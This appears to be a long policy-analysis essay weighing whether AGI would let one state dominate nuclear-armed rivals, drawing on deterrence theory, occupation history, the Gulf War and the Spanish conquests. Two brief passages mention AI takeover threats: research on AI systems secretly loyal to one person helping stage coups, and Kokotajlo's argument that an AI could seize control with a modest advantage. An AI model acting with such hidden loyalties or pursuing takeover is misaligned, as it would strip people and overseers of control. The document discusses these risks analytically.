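The formula doesn't include the size of the American economy, and wealth and better AI help the United States in this auction only if they reduce the damage it would suffer. Even if a defence prevented 90% of that damage, Kim could still outbid the United States. The model also leaves out bluffing. Neither side knows exactly how much the other cares, so a president who wrongly expected Kim to give in could start a war that both wanted to avoid.

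### North Korea and the thousandfold gap

North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and about 7 percent of America's. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States and South Korea together have a 1,000-fold economic advantage over North Korea but can do little to make it change course on matters it cares about. Fearon argues that before nuclear weapons, a state like North Korea would have been helpless against a determined major power unless another major power protected it. He thinks North Korea no longer needs such an ally to deter an invasion.

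Nuclear weapons are only one of the reasons nobody has invaded North Korea. Kim's family had ruled for more than half a century before the country's first nuclear test in 2006. China was an ally throughout, and Seoul is close enough to the border for North Korea to devastate it with conventional weapons, as Fearon notes. The case is stronger evidence about economic pressure, because the United States failed to stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons even when North Korea had none to threaten with.

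It also covers a bigger economic gap than AGI is likely to open between the United States and China for a long time. The two economies are roughly the same size, so the American one would have to double about ten times to become 1,000 times as large as China's, even if China's didn't grow at all. Binder expects a fully automated economy to double every year, and even at that rate it would take ten years.

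But proponents expect a technological gap as well as an economic one. North Korea's weapons deter the United States because American forces can't reliably find or stop them all, which a state with superintelligence might be able to do. The example therefore shows that wealth alone doesn't overcome a nuclear deterrent, but not whether wealth combined with a technological lead of decades could.

Proponents could also question whether North Korea's position is much of a consolation. Its government is safe from invasion, but the country is poor and has little influence abroad. If AGI reduced China or the United States to that position, the leading state would dominate most of the world without entering its rival's territory.

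### What nuclear weapons would leave unprotected

Goldstein and Salib, who teach philosophy and law, argue that the most important question about the race for AGI is whether nuclear deterrence survives it. If it does, they think, the winner will not rule the world. The winner would still gain a lot, because a state can credibly threaten nuclear war only over things that matter enough to it. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion didn't threaten the existence of the United States.

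They therefore expect a state with AGI to get much better at winning proxy wars, in which nuclear powers back opposite sides without attacking each other directly. The state might start many more of these wars, though the risk of all-out nuclear war need not rise much if it left nuclear-armed states alone. If the United States lost the race to AGI, it could still deter an invasion of its own territory, but its nuclear threats probably couldn't stop China from expanding in the South China Sea. It would lose what they call "the power to police the globe".

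Goldstein and Salib assume that the side with stronger conventional forces usually wins proxy wars. The record is mixed, since the United States lost in Vietnam and the Soviet Union lost in Afghanistan. AGI would help its owner most where victory depends on destroying armies and holding thinly populated territory. Fearon accepts that AGI might help a state seize marginal territory, much as drones helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh.

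Only nine states have nuclear weapons, so most states lack the protection that Fearon describes. Some of them might try to build their own. Fearon worries that AGI could make this easier, and a government that feared domination would have a strong reason to try. A leading state that wanted to exploit its advantage would have to act before its targets succeeded, or stop them from trying.

### Routes around nuclear weapons

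Some proponents think AGI could let a state force even a nuclear-armed rival to give in on matters the rival considers vital, without affecting its nuclear forces. Winter-Levy agrees that new forms of competition may bypass the nuclear balance, but he doubts they would overcome it.

**Disabling infrastructure.** A cyberattack on power, water and banking could badly hurt a country without immediately killing millions. Weisiger replies that no cyberattack has ever shut down a whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia had strong reasons to use its best tools. That record would be a poor guide if the attacker's AI were years ahead of the defender's, because people did most of the work on both sides in past cyberattacks.

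Fearon replies that nuclear weapons already let states devastate one another's populations from afar, so a new way of doing it adds little. The victim could answer a ruinous cyberattack by raising the risk of nuclear war. This argument holds even against a far superior attacker, provided the victim's nuclear forces and the communications they need survive. It is weaker if the victim can't tell who attacked, or if the damage builds up so slowly that no single day's damage justifies a nuclear threat.

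Fearon is more worried about an attacker that could disable its rival's military networks while keeping its own secure. He thinks this could greatly help the attacker's conventional forces, at least for a while. If both sides could break into each other's networks, neither could trust its own equipment, which might make both more cautious about starting a war.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which opposes a race for dominance, suggests that AI able to replace human workers could give its developer a large economic advantage even if the AI became no more capable, and that the developer might use this advantage to gain stable control. Sanctions would be the usual way to do this, but Winter-Levy says they have a very mixed record against nuclear-armed states. The United States has an economy about 15 times the size of Russia's and still has limited influence over what Russia does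 on matters Russia cares about.

A much larger economy would strengthen a state's offers as well as its threats. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a plan in which a coalition of democracies uses its lead to press other states into an agreement not to build superintelligence. In return, the coalition would share the peaceful benefits of its own superintelligence and promise not to interfere in their affairs. Neither Russia nor North Korea has turned down an offer on that scale, so the skeptics' examples are little evidence of whether it would work. But a rival would have to believe the promise, and it would be giving up the technology it would need if the coalition broke its word.

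**Mass persuasion.** *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also asks whether a project could gain a decisive advantage through propaganda and manipulation alone. Weisiger doubts that any message, however well written, could persuade soldiers or citizens to act against their core interests. He thinks people would probably become more nationalistic if they suspected that a foreign AI had written what they were reading. Fearon calls the idea of an AI that could persuade huge majorities of any opinion "fanciful", and expects more distrust and division instead.

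A state with vastly better AI might not need to win over another country's people. Dividing them could be enough if it left their government too weak or distracted to stand firm in a crisis. Fearon ranks subversion among the main dangers of AGI, though he expects it to come from many states and small groups. Subversion is also a risky way to control a nuclear-armed state, because a government that becomes easier to pressure may also become less able to control its weapons.

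**Gradual pressure.** A leading state could make a series of small demands, none worth a nuclear war to its rival. It might take over a disputed reef one year, force a neutral country to change sides the next, and then restrict the rival's shipping. Much better conventional forces would make each step fairly easy, and the rival would have to decide each time whether to raise the risk of nuclear war.

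Suppose the leader makes a demand that matters as much to its rival as avoiding nuclear war, and splits it into 20 equal parts. By the formula above, the rival should accept up to about a 5 percent risk of nuclear war to refuse any one part. But nobody can set that risk so precisely, and refusing all 20 parts at a 2 percent risk each would carry a total risk of 33 percent.

The skeptics' best reply is that a sensible government would consider the whole series of demands. If giving way on the first demand invites the second, refusing the first is worth much more than a twentieth of the total. The leader also gains only a twentieth of its prize each time, so it has little reason to accept much risk. But a government would need to recognise the series early and convince its rival that it would resist. It could try to do this by announcing in advance which step would bring retaliation, but Karl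 Mueller warns in Kreps and colleagues that an opponent can learn from such a red line how far it can safely go.

Of the four routes, gradual pressure benefits most from a gap larger than any so far. A bigger lead lets the leader take each step faster and more easily, and the leader does not have to survive nuclear retaliation or change anyone's mind. It could push its rival out of one region after another, but its demands would become more dangerous as they approached the rival's own territory and government.

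### Ruling a disarmed rival

Goldstein and Salib think a nuclear power could dictate terms to the rest of the world if its AGI could disable every other arsenal. It might demand tribute or annex large areas. They are unsure whether AGI could disable those arsenals, and they expect threatened states to take desperate measures first, such as building their own versions of the Soviet Dead Hand.

They add that a weaker state could threaten to set off a hidden nuclear stockpile on its own land, causing a nuclear winter that would harm everyone. Missile defence couldn't prevent this, because the state wouldn't need missiles. But the threat may be weaker than it sounds, because studies of nuclear winter assume that burning cities fill the upper atmosphere with soot, and bombs exploding in a remote desert would produce much less of it.

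Even after disarming its rival, the leading state might struggle to control it. Weisiger argues that the United States had enough military power in Afghanistan and Iraq but still couldn't impose the form of government it wanted. He also notes that nuclear powers have often struggled against countries without nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy similarly points out that Vietnam and the Taliban both defeated the United States despite its overwhelming technological superiority.

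These cases are good evidence that winning battles doesn't make people obey, but the United States fought under limits that may not apply to a state with AGI. It wanted local governments that could survive without it. It avoided some of the most brutal methods, and its voters grew tired of the deaths and the expense. It also depended on soldiers who went home after a year or so and often couldn't speak the local language.

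AI could remove several of these limits. Dario Amodei wrote in a January 2026 essay that autocracies need people to carry out their orders, and that people often refuse orders they find too inhumane. He thought AI-enabled autocracies would not have this limit. thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a commentary on the essay, adds that a state would no longer need large numbers of people willing to do what it wants. Amodei was writing about governments repressing their own citizens, but the same machines could police a conquered country. They could also listen to every phone call in the local language, and losing them would cause little grief at home.

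The US military's 2006 counterinsurgency manual gives 20 soldiers or police per 1,000 residents as a commonly accepted minimum. At that ratio, occupying China, which has about 1.4 billion people, would take roughly 28 million. Even if every humanoid robot could do a soldier's job, building that many would take three to six years of world production at the highest rate Denain and Rivière think plausible for 2030. Good surveillance might reduce the number needed, but a hostile population would work hard to defeat it.

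The leading state might not want to govern its rival. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* points out that a state with a decisive advantage could use it to stop every other AI programme by force, which would make its lead permanent. It would have to find and destroy large data centres, but it would not need to win anyone's loyalty. After the Gulf War, American and allied aircraft patrolled large parts of Iraq's airspace for more than a decade while Saddam Hussein went on governing. For a state that only wants to prevent its rival from rearming, this is a better comparison than the failures in Afghanistan and Vietnam.

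How hard it would be to dominate other countries depends on what the leading state wants. Keeping a rival disarmed would be easiest. Collecting tribute would be harder, because the state would have to keep punishing people who refused to pay. Changing how a country governs itself, which was the aim in Afghanistan and Iraq, requires the most cooperation from the population. Robots could replace soldiers and officials, but it is unclear whether they could make people accept a government they hated, or whether a sufficiently ruthless state would care whether they did.

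Moral and political limits could matter more than technical ones. Winter-Levy notes that when only the United States had nuclear weapons, its leaders did not believe the public would accept a surprise attack on the Soviet Union. A democracy with AGI might refrain from attacking for the same reason, while an autocracy might not. This gives proponents in democracies a reason to care who gets AGI first, even if their own countries would never use it for conquest.

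The leading state would also have to control its own AI systems. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argues that advanced AI will probably have goals of its own, so a plan to dominate the world with it may be flawed from the start. Fearon cites research by Davidson and others on AI-enabled coups, in which AI systems secretly loyal to one person help that person seize power. An army of robots that never refused an order would make such a coup easier. The state that gained a decisive advantage might therefore end up ruled by a small group of its leaders, or by AI systems.

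### Attacks based on a false belief

Governments won't know in advance which side is right. Mueller argues in Kreps and colleagues that what leaders believe about AGI matters more for peace and stability than what it can do. A state could attack because it mistakenly fears a rival's progress, and a state that already had AGI might attack to stop others from catching up.

Mueller says that a state losing the AI race might attack even if it could not win outright, accepting heavy damage to its own AI industry if it could do more damage to its rival's.

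In the RAND exercises that Predd and colleagues describe, participants' beliefs about a first-mover advantage affected how seriously they considered measures that could make a crisis with China more dangerous. Participants also wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether such an advantage would last.

An attack may be less likely than this suggests. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Neither would know enough about the other's progress to justify a war, and there is no obvious point at which to strike. Mueller adds that China's leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, then copy the technology and put it to better use.

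Sabotage is a bigger danger than open attack because it can require few resources and the victim may not be able to prove who did it. The threat of retaliation won't deter a government that expects to stay hidden. But small, secret attacks usually do less damage, so a government that feared domination might feel it needed a larger attack.

Mueller's argument implies that proponents may increase the risk of war if they persuade governments that the first state to build AGI will rule the world, whether or not the claim is true. Lalwani therefore wants governments to be careful with statements about racing for wonder weapons. Weisiger likewise thinks the military use of AI will be destabilising only if leaders believe exaggerated claims about its immediate effects. But skeptics can also cause harm if they persuade a government to ignore a threat that turns out to be real.

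### Riding out the transition

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose a policy that doesn't depend on settling the argument. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways of countering an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons as they appear. The strategy draws on developments that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable. Its first priority is to avoid a strategic disaster on the way to AGI and keep as many options open as possible afterwards. It does not aim to win the race to AGI or to slow it down. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, also argues that resilience and risk management should be central to national AI strategy.

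If the skeptics are right, the United States would have spent money on spare data centres and better defences that it might have needed anyway, without provoking a war over a weapon that didn't exist. If AGI brings a large but gradual advantage, as moderate proponents expect, those defences would give the country time to adapt. The policy would help least if the boldest proponents are right and a lead of a few months is enough to overcome every defence, because an attack could then leave the country unable to respond.

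Resilience also has drawbacks. Mueller points out elsewhere that a state has to pay for most defences in advance and that strict security can slow its own research. Protecting only some of the targets may achieve little, because an attacker can attack the others.

The strategy also conflicts with Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the standoff described by Hendrycks and colleagues, in which each state holds back because its rivals could sabotage its project. If American data centres became very hard to sabotage, China would lose that way of stopping an American bid for dominance. A Chinese government that believed the proponents might therefore want to strike before the new defences were ready. Frelinger and Mueller's approach is safest if the United States can also reassure China about how it would use AGI. Mueller considers this an ambitious hope given present relations.

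### What to look for in crises and occupations

The clearest test of Fearon's auction model would be a crisis in which a state with a large lead in AI demanded something vital from a nuclear-armed rival, such as its territory or its nuclear weapons. If the rival gave in while it could still retaliate, that would be strong evidence against the model. Concessions over distant islands or allied governments wouldn't count against it, because the model allows for them, but a long run of such concessions would support the proponents' argument about gradual pressure.

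A cyberattack that blacked out most of a large, well-defended country for weeks would overturn Weisiger's argument based on the historical record. The victim's response would be even more informative. If the victim threatened nuclear retaliation and the attacker stopped, that would support the skeptics.

Experiments could test mass persuasion by telling people that a foreign AI may be trying to influence them, then measuring whether the AI changes their views on something that affects their own safety or income. If the changes lasted for months, skeptics would have to take mass persuasion more seriously as a route to political control. If people mostly became more suspicious, as Fearon and Weisiger expect, proponents should give it little weight.

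The strongest evidence about occupation would come from a government trying to control a hostile region mainly with machines. If a few thousand officials with robots and AI surveillance could keep order there for years, Afghanistan and Vietnam would be much weaker guides to future occupations. If the machines won every firefight but the population still hid the rebels and ignored the officials, proponents would have to accept that replacing soldiers with machines isn't enough to gain political control.

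## Whether past military technologies are a guide to general intelligence

Nobody has fought a war with AGI, so both sides argue from past wars. Skeptics mostly cite inventions that gave their first owners only a temporary or limited advantage, such as tanks, aircraft, drones and the atomic bomb. Proponents cite wars in which the weaker side could not counter the other side's technology, especially the 1991 Gulf War and the Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the sixteenth century. In all these cases, technology was only one of several causes of the outcome.

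### Tanks, aircraft and drones

British tanks broke through the German lines at Cambrai in November 1917, but the Germans retook most of the ground within about two weeks. Tanks had their greatest early success in 1940, when Germany conquered France in six weeks. France and its allies had at least as many tanks as Germany, but the Germans concentrated theirs and sent them through the Ardennes, a hilly forest where the French expected no major attack. Weisiger calls this a tremendous gamble. If the French and British generals had recognised the plan sooner, they could have cut off and encircled the attackers.

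Other armies soon learned to stop tanks. In North Africa, German defenders in 1942 and British defenders in 1943 repelled tank attacks with very low losses. This supports the skeptics' claim that opponents adapt, but these defenses came too late for France, which spent four years under occupation.

Air power has a similarly mixed record. Malkasian writes in *Long-term Implications of Gulf War on US Strategy and Concepts* that the wars in Bosnia and Kosovo in the 1990s strengthened the American belief that air power could achieve most US goals. In Kosovo, Serbia gave in after months of bombing. But large local armies were fighting on the ground in both wars, so the bombing may not have been enough by itself.

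Drones helped Azerbaijan attack in Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine defend itself against Russia. Fearon, in Kreps and colleagues, guesses that AGI would help defenders more than attackers once several states had it, because attackers have to cross open ground, exposed to better sensors and more accurate weapons. Drones have also drawn quick countermeasures. Both armies in Ukraine jammed the drones' radio control links, and engineers replaced the radio with long fibre-optic cables, which cannot be jammed. Dumbacher points to Ukrainian fields strewn with this cable as a reminder of how adversaries would respond to AGI.

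### The American atomic monopoly

Only the United States had atomic bombs between 1945 and August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first. This was the closest any state in modern times has come to the kind of advantage that proponents describe, yet the Soviet Union kept installing communist governments in eastern Europe. In June 1948 it blocked the roads and railways to West Berlin. The United States sent bombers to Britain as a warning but relied mainly on flying food and coal into the city.

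The American monopoly on nuclear weapons was weaker than it sounds. The United States had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948, and its bombers needed foreign bases to reach most Soviet cities. A 1949 American military study concluded that even an atomic attack on 70 cities would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. Soviet troops could meanwhile have overrun much of western Europe. American leaders also doubted that the public would accept a surprise attack.

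Proponents can reply that the United States led in one scarce weapon, while a state with AGI might lead in sensors, missile defence and production at once. Such a lead would remove most of the technical reasons for restraint but not the political ones. It is unclear how reassuring the political reasons are, since the evidence for them comes from one democracy over four years.

The case is stronger evidence about ordinary disputes. Weisiger doubts that even a reliable nuclear monopoly would let a state win them, and the Berlin blockade supports his view. The Soviet government evidently judged, correctly, that the United States would not use atomic bombs over access to a city.

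### What happened in the Gulf War

Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War to show the military advantage of a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Less than Splendid Little War* reports that American generals had also presented the war as a model for the future. The political scientist Stephen Biddle thinks both readings overstate the role of technology.

In *Victory Misunderstood*, Biddle (1996) asks why the American-led coalition lost so few people in the 1991 Gulf War. He counts 240 dead among 795,000 troops, less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in the Six-Day War of 1967. Every published forecast of its losses had been too high. The closest was too high by a factor of three, and most were too high by a factor of more than ten.

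If better tanks explained this, units with older tanks should have had heavier losses. Two US Marine divisions fought mainly with 1960s tanks that lacked the Army's heat-detecting sights and modern armour, yet they lost fewer tanks than the Army did. Biddle also cites hundreds of mock battles at an Army training centre in California, where American units with the newest tanks almost always lost to a resident force that simulated Soviet T-72s, the best tanks Iraq had.

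The resident force made few mistakes, while the Iraqis made many. On 26 February 1991, in the Battle of 73 Easting, nine American tanks and 12 lighter armoured vehicles hit 37 Iraqi tanks and 32 other armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. The Iraqis belonged to the elite Republican Guard, and they fought back. But they had piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The piles were visible from thousands of metres away and could not stop a shell. Iraqi lookouts sent no warning, so many crews were outside their tanks when the attack began. Some apparently mistook the first explosions for an air raid and ran to their shelters.

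The Iraqis' lack of skill doesn't explain the low losses either, because equally unskilled armies had inflicted far heavier losses in earlier wars. Biddle concludes that modern weapons make mistakes much more damaging. A tank with heat-detecting sights can destroy a badly hidden opponent from 3 kilometres away in a sandstorm, but the sights can't detect one that is properly concealed below ground. In computer simulations of the Battle of 73 Easting, American losses rose about tenfold without the advanced technology. Biddle argues that losses would also have been much higher if the Iraqis had made no mistakes.

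Other analysts disagreed, and Biddle replied to them in 1997. His reply, *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, describes Daryl Press's view that either the technology or the difference in skill would have been enough. Press argued that Iraqi shells couldn't penetrate the newest American tank even at close range. Biddle answered that Iraqi gunners destroyed four of these tanks in one battle by hitting them from the side or rear. He also objected that Press was explaining why the victory was one-sided, when Biddle's own question was why the winning side lost so few soldiers.

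For the debate about AGI, Press's question may matter more. A state could dominate its rivals even if it lost 5,000 soldiers in a war instead of 240, and Biddle says nobody was surprised that the coalition won. His findings therefore weaken Aschenbrenner's claim that technology produced a victory with so few losses, but they don't show that a better Iraqi army could have held Kuwait.

They do show that the result depended on the opponent. China's armed forces have studied the Gulf War closely and are unlikely to repeat Iraq's simplest errors, although The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018) argues that they drew lessons mainly about joint operations and paid too little attention to skill. AI could also supply some of that skill. Even an AI that was not the best in the world could tell an army to dig in its tanks and treat a silent lookout as a warning, so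 a rival a few months behind in AI could probably avoid such mistakes. But a superintelligence might find equally damaging mistakes in what today's experts consider a competent defence, which could leave a well-trained army as exposed as the Iraqis were.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes three conquests by very small European forces. Kokotajlo uses them to argue that an AI might take over the world with only a modest advantage, but the same argument could apply to a state advised by AI.

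| Leader | European force | What he took | What else helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, 1519–21 | About 500 at first, 1,000 at the end | Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital | 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors; smallpox |
| Francisco Pizarro, from 1532 | 168 at first | The Inca empire, over about 40 years | An Inca civil war, an epidemic and local allies |
| Afonso de Albuquerque, 1506–13 | Usually about 1,000 | Important ports around the Indian Ocean | Better ships and local allies |

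Kokotajlo argues that technology can't be the whole explanation. The Aztecs and Incas had no steel armour, horses or guns, but they could still kill Spaniards, and some of Afonso's enemies had more cannon than he did. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment would have conquered Mexico. He guesses that the Europeans were also better at strategy and diplomacy, because they had done this sort of thing before. An AI might have a similar advantage without inventing new weapons.

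Readers objected that he had neglected disease. He added a caveat that such takeovers might need a time of chaos, then withdrew it after reading three long history books. His best answer to the objection is Afonso's campaign, which involved neither plague nor civil war. But Afonso's aim was more limited, since he wanted ports and did not try to conquer the empires behind them.

Historians now describe the Spanish conquests differently. Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, reviews eight recent books and says that the question scholars asked for centuries, how a few Spaniards defeated huge empires, is misleading. Stefan Rinke, one of the historians reviewed, treats the fall of Tenochtitlan as the end of a larger war among the peoples of the region. The Tlaxcalans and others joined the Spaniards for their own aims. By Kokotajlo's figures, Spaniards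 made up only about 1 percent of the army in the final assault. Alan Covey, another of the historians, gives examples of the Incas adapting too, by capturing horses and forcing Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder.

This research counts against any account that attributes the Spaniards' success mainly to their weapons. It fits better with Kokotajlo's emphasis on alliances, but if local leaders often started those alliances, the Spaniards needed less cunning than he supposes. He can still point out that the Spaniards ended up ruling their allies, and ask why no local ruler used the Spaniards in the same way. Part of the answer is that more Europeans kept arriving, while disease kept killing the local population for decades.

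His claim that the conquerors rarely failed is weaker. Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, of whom four survived. Afonso himself failed to take Aden in 1513, which left a major trade route outside Portuguese control.

The Aztecs and Incas also knew almost nothing about the people they were facing. Pizarro could copy Cortés's trick of seizing the emperor because the Incas had not heard how it ended in Mexico. The Chinese government, by contrast, can read Aschenbrenner, follow American AI companies and prepare. Potential allies would also be better informed. If a state used AI to recruit them against a rival, they could read how Spain later broke its treaties with the peoples who had helped it.

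### Choosing what to compare AGI with

Proponents and skeptics may disagree about which past battles are relevant to AGI even when they agree on what happened in them. Dumbacher groups AGI with information technologies such as electricity, the internet and automation, which changed both war and civilian life but did not let any one state rule the others. She notes that people compared earlier technologies of this kind to nuclear weapons, and that scholars later found some of those comparisons misleading.

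*The Singleton Paradox* (Zweibelson, 2023) suggests that AI may be entirely unlike earlier advances in warfare, including nuclear weapons. *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged* supports this view by noting that military theorists have always assumed that people direct technological change, whether they were writing about the stirrup or the Industrial Revolution. If machines directed it instead, earlier inventions could be a poor guide to what came next.

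A forecast can depend more on the choice of comparison than on anything else. Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst thinks AGI has a 5 percent chance of giving one state a decisive advantage if it resembles earlier military inventions, and a 55 percent chance if it resembles a meeting between societies with very different levels of technology. If she is 90 percent sure that the first comparison is right, her overall estimate is 10 percent. If she thinks the two are equally likely to be right, it is 30 percent. Two people who have read the same history could therefore make very different forecasts.

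### One invention or many at once

The disagreement is easier to settle if it is about the speed of invention rather than which category of technology AGI belongs to. A tank is a single invention, and human planners had years to find an answer to it. AGI might produce inventions so quickly that a rival would still be working on an answer to the first when the tenth arrived. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner imagines an army going from horses and rifles to modern tanks in a couple of years, to supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles a couple of years later, and then to stealth aircraft.

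On average, the number of weapons a rival cannot yet counter equals the time it needs to counter each one divided by the time between new weapons. The table gives made-up examples.

| Time between the leader's new weapons | Time the rival needs to answer each | Unanswered weapons, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2 years | 0.4 |
| 6 months | 2 years | 4 |
| 6 months | 3 months | 0.5 |
| 1 month | 3 months | 3 |

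The first row resembles much of the twentieth century, when rivals could often answer every important weapon the leader had. Proponents expect something like the second row. Skeptics can point to the third, in which AI speeds up the rival's responses nearly as much as the leader's inventions, leaving the leader hardly better off than in the first row. The leader therefore gains much only if AI speeds up its inventions much more than its rival's responses.

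The formula counts a weapon only once troops have it, so slow factories and slow training reduce the leader's advantage. It also treats each weapon as separate, so it can overstate or understate that advantage. It can overstate it because some old defences work against many new weapons. An army that spreads out and digs in, for example, protects itself against shells, aircraft and drones at the same time. The formula can understate the advantage because new weapons can make one another more effective, so four that the enemy can't yet counter could be worth much more than four times as much as one. Biddle explains that in the Gulf War, weeks of bombing drove Iraqi crews out of their tanks, which made the surprise ground attack far more destructive.

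### What faster invention would have changed

AI would have affected some causes of the older outcomes more than others.

| Case | Speed of human thought and invention | Physics and geography | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, 1940 | Allied generals recognised the German plan too late | Forest helped hide the advance, and the sea stopped it | Britain refused to make peace |
| Atomic monopoly, 1945–49 | Soviet scientists needed four years to build a bomb | Bombs were scarce and targets far away | American leaders would not start a war |
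| Gulf War, 1991 | Iraqi officers didn't correct obvious mistakes | Flat desert offered little cover | No major power fought for Iraq |
| Aztecs and Incas | They had little time to study the newcomers | They had no immunity to smallpox and couldn't reach Spain | Local enemies joined the Spaniards |

AI would change the first column most, though not always in the leader's favour. A good AI adviser might have recognised the German plan in time or corrected the Iraqi positions. It might also have helped the United States build more bombs during its nuclear monopoly, or helped the Soviet Union end that monopoly sooner. The effect depends on which side has the AI and how far apart the two sides are.

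Physical obstacles are harder to overcome, because someone has to build a machine to do it. Germany knew how to cross the English Channel in 1940 but lacked the ships and the control of the air. Still, people often mistake the limits of current engineering for limits of physics. An atomic bomb was physically possible in 1900, when nobody had imagined how to make one.

The political causes mostly existed before the new weapons arrived. The Tlaxcalans, for example, were already hostile to the Aztecs when Cortés landed. An AI might be very good at finding such hostility, but it would find less to exploit in a rival with few internal enemies. This is a reason to expect an AI lead to be worth much more against a divided country than a united one, even if the two countries had the same weapons.

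### Why a perfect mind can still lose

Weisiger argues more generally that competitors learn not to be predictable, so even a perfect intelligence would lose a significant part of the time. Game theorists illustrate this with matching pennies, a game in which two players each secretly choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. A player who decides by tossing a fair coin wins half the time against anyone, however clever.

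In a military version, an attacker can take the northern or the southern road, and the defender has enough troops to guard only one. The attacker wins only if it takes the unguarded road. If the defender tosses a coin to choose which one to guard, the attacker has a 50 percent chance of winning, even if a superintelligence plans the attack. Fearon adds that a general could toss the coin in private, and no AI could know the result before the order went out.

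The 50 percent figure depends on the rules of the game, which technology can change. If better sensors let the attacker identify the guarded road in 80 percent of attacks, it wins all of those attacks and half of the rest. Enough drones could also let it win 60 percent of its attacks on the guarded road.

| What the attacker has | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Better plans only | 50% |
| Sensors that reveal the guarded road 80% of the time | 90% |
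| Forces that win 60% of the time on the guarded road | 80% |
| Both | 96% |

The same is true of hiding. A missile launcher that moves at random among ten tunnels has a 90 percent chance of surviving an attack by one missile, but an attacker with ten good missiles can hit every tunnel. Moving at random makes the launcher's location hard to predict, but an attacker can still detect it or build enough missiles to cover every tunnel, and proponents expect AGI to help with both. A defender can respond by digging more tunnels, so the outcome again depends on sensors, production and cost.

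An inventor can also use an option that isn't in the game, such as flying over both roads. Weisiger's argument applies best when both sides know all the options, and proponents expect AGI to change that.

His argument is also stronger for a single decision than for a long war. If a side has a 60 percent chance of winning each battle, and no single defeat is fatal, it has about a 98 percent chance of winning most of 101 battles. Luck averages out, so a modest advantage can decide the war. A nuclear first strike happens only once, so an attacker with a 60 percent chance of success would be taking a very serious risk.

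Weisiger also expects AI to have blind spots that a determined opponent could find. The board game Go provides good evidence for this. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur, won 14 of 15 games against a leading Go program, though the best professionals can't beat programs of that kind. He used a strategy that another program had discovered by searching for weaknesses. Armies can rarely test an enemy's system that many times before a war, but they would have a much stronger reason to look for weaknesses.

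### The Calvinball objection

Fearon complains that some arguments about AGI resemble Calvinball, a game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* in which the players make up the rules as they go. If a skeptic finds a defence against one imagined capability, a proponent can always imagine another that defeats it. Fearon thinks people can't usefully discuss policy if they may assume any ability the laws of physics allow, because there would then be infinitely many threats and no protection from any of them.

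He also argues that if AGI really could do anything, no government could be trusted with it, including one's own. The sensible policy would then be to stop all work on it everywhere, by force if necessary, instead of racing to build it.

The objection is a good defence against arguments that never commit to anything, but leaving out every invention that nobody can yet describe also biases a forecast. A planner in 1900 trying to list the military technologies of 1950 would probably have missed radar and almost certainly the atomic bomb. If AGI produced a century of progress in a decade, today's lists would probably omit the most important results too.

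Skeptics also rely on unknown inventions when they assume that a defence will always turn up. Fearon writes that he would be surprised if there were no clever way to make a nuclear command network's radio links impenetrable. He may well be right, but he can't fully describe the invention this would require. Unknown inventions could help either side, and Aschenbrenner himself expects new weapons and new defences to upset deterrence repeatedly.

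An analyst can account for unknown inventions without assuming that anything is possible. The first step is to estimate how often a revolutionary weapon appears. If such weapons arrive at random, on average once per century of ordinary progress, the chance of at least one in the next century's worth of progress is about 63 percent. The second step is to estimate how often such a weapon lets its owner dominate everyone else before they catch up. The atomic bomb is the clearest example of a revolutionary weapon, and it did not give its owner that dominance. One example proves very little, but with this approach, both sides have to state their assumptions.

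Proponents should also say what an imagined weapon needs besides intelligence. "AGI will find the submarines" is too vague for a skeptic to examine unless proponents add details, such as that it will use 100,000 drones, built in two years and tested against decoys.

### Signs that the old pattern is holding or breaking

The wars of 2025 and 2026 offer limited evidence so far. Weisiger wrote in November 2025 that the war in Ukraine followed the familiar pattern, with every innovation leading to another that limited its effects. An opinion article from Common Dreams on the wars in Ukraine and Iran concludes that new technology sometimes wins and older tactics sometimes do, though a systematic comparison would be much stronger evidence than a commentator's judgement. The armies in these wars used AI for particular jobs, such as guiding drones and choosing targets. Their opponents' success in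 adapting is weak evidence of how those opponents would cope with a machine that could invent new kinds of weapon.

How long each army takes to counter a new weapon effectively would be a better guide than who won each battle. If both armies' response times fell together as they used more AI, the old pattern of adaptation would be holding. Skeptics should doubt that adaptation will protect the weaker side if one side kept introducing new weapons faster while its opponent still needed months to counter each one.

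They should worry even more if general defences such as dispersal, digging in and decoys stopped working against an army with better AI. Jamming protects against a particular drone, and engineers expect to lose that protection eventually, but digging in has helped soldiers survive new weapons for more than a century.

The training centre in California could test Biddle's explanation. Its resident force usually beats visiting units with better tanks because it makes so few mistakes. If the visiting units started winning regularly after they received advanced AI, and the resident force had only an older model, that would suggest a lead in AI can overcome a skilled defence. If the resident force kept winning with the older model, proponents should stop using the Gulf War to predict what would happen to a competent rival.

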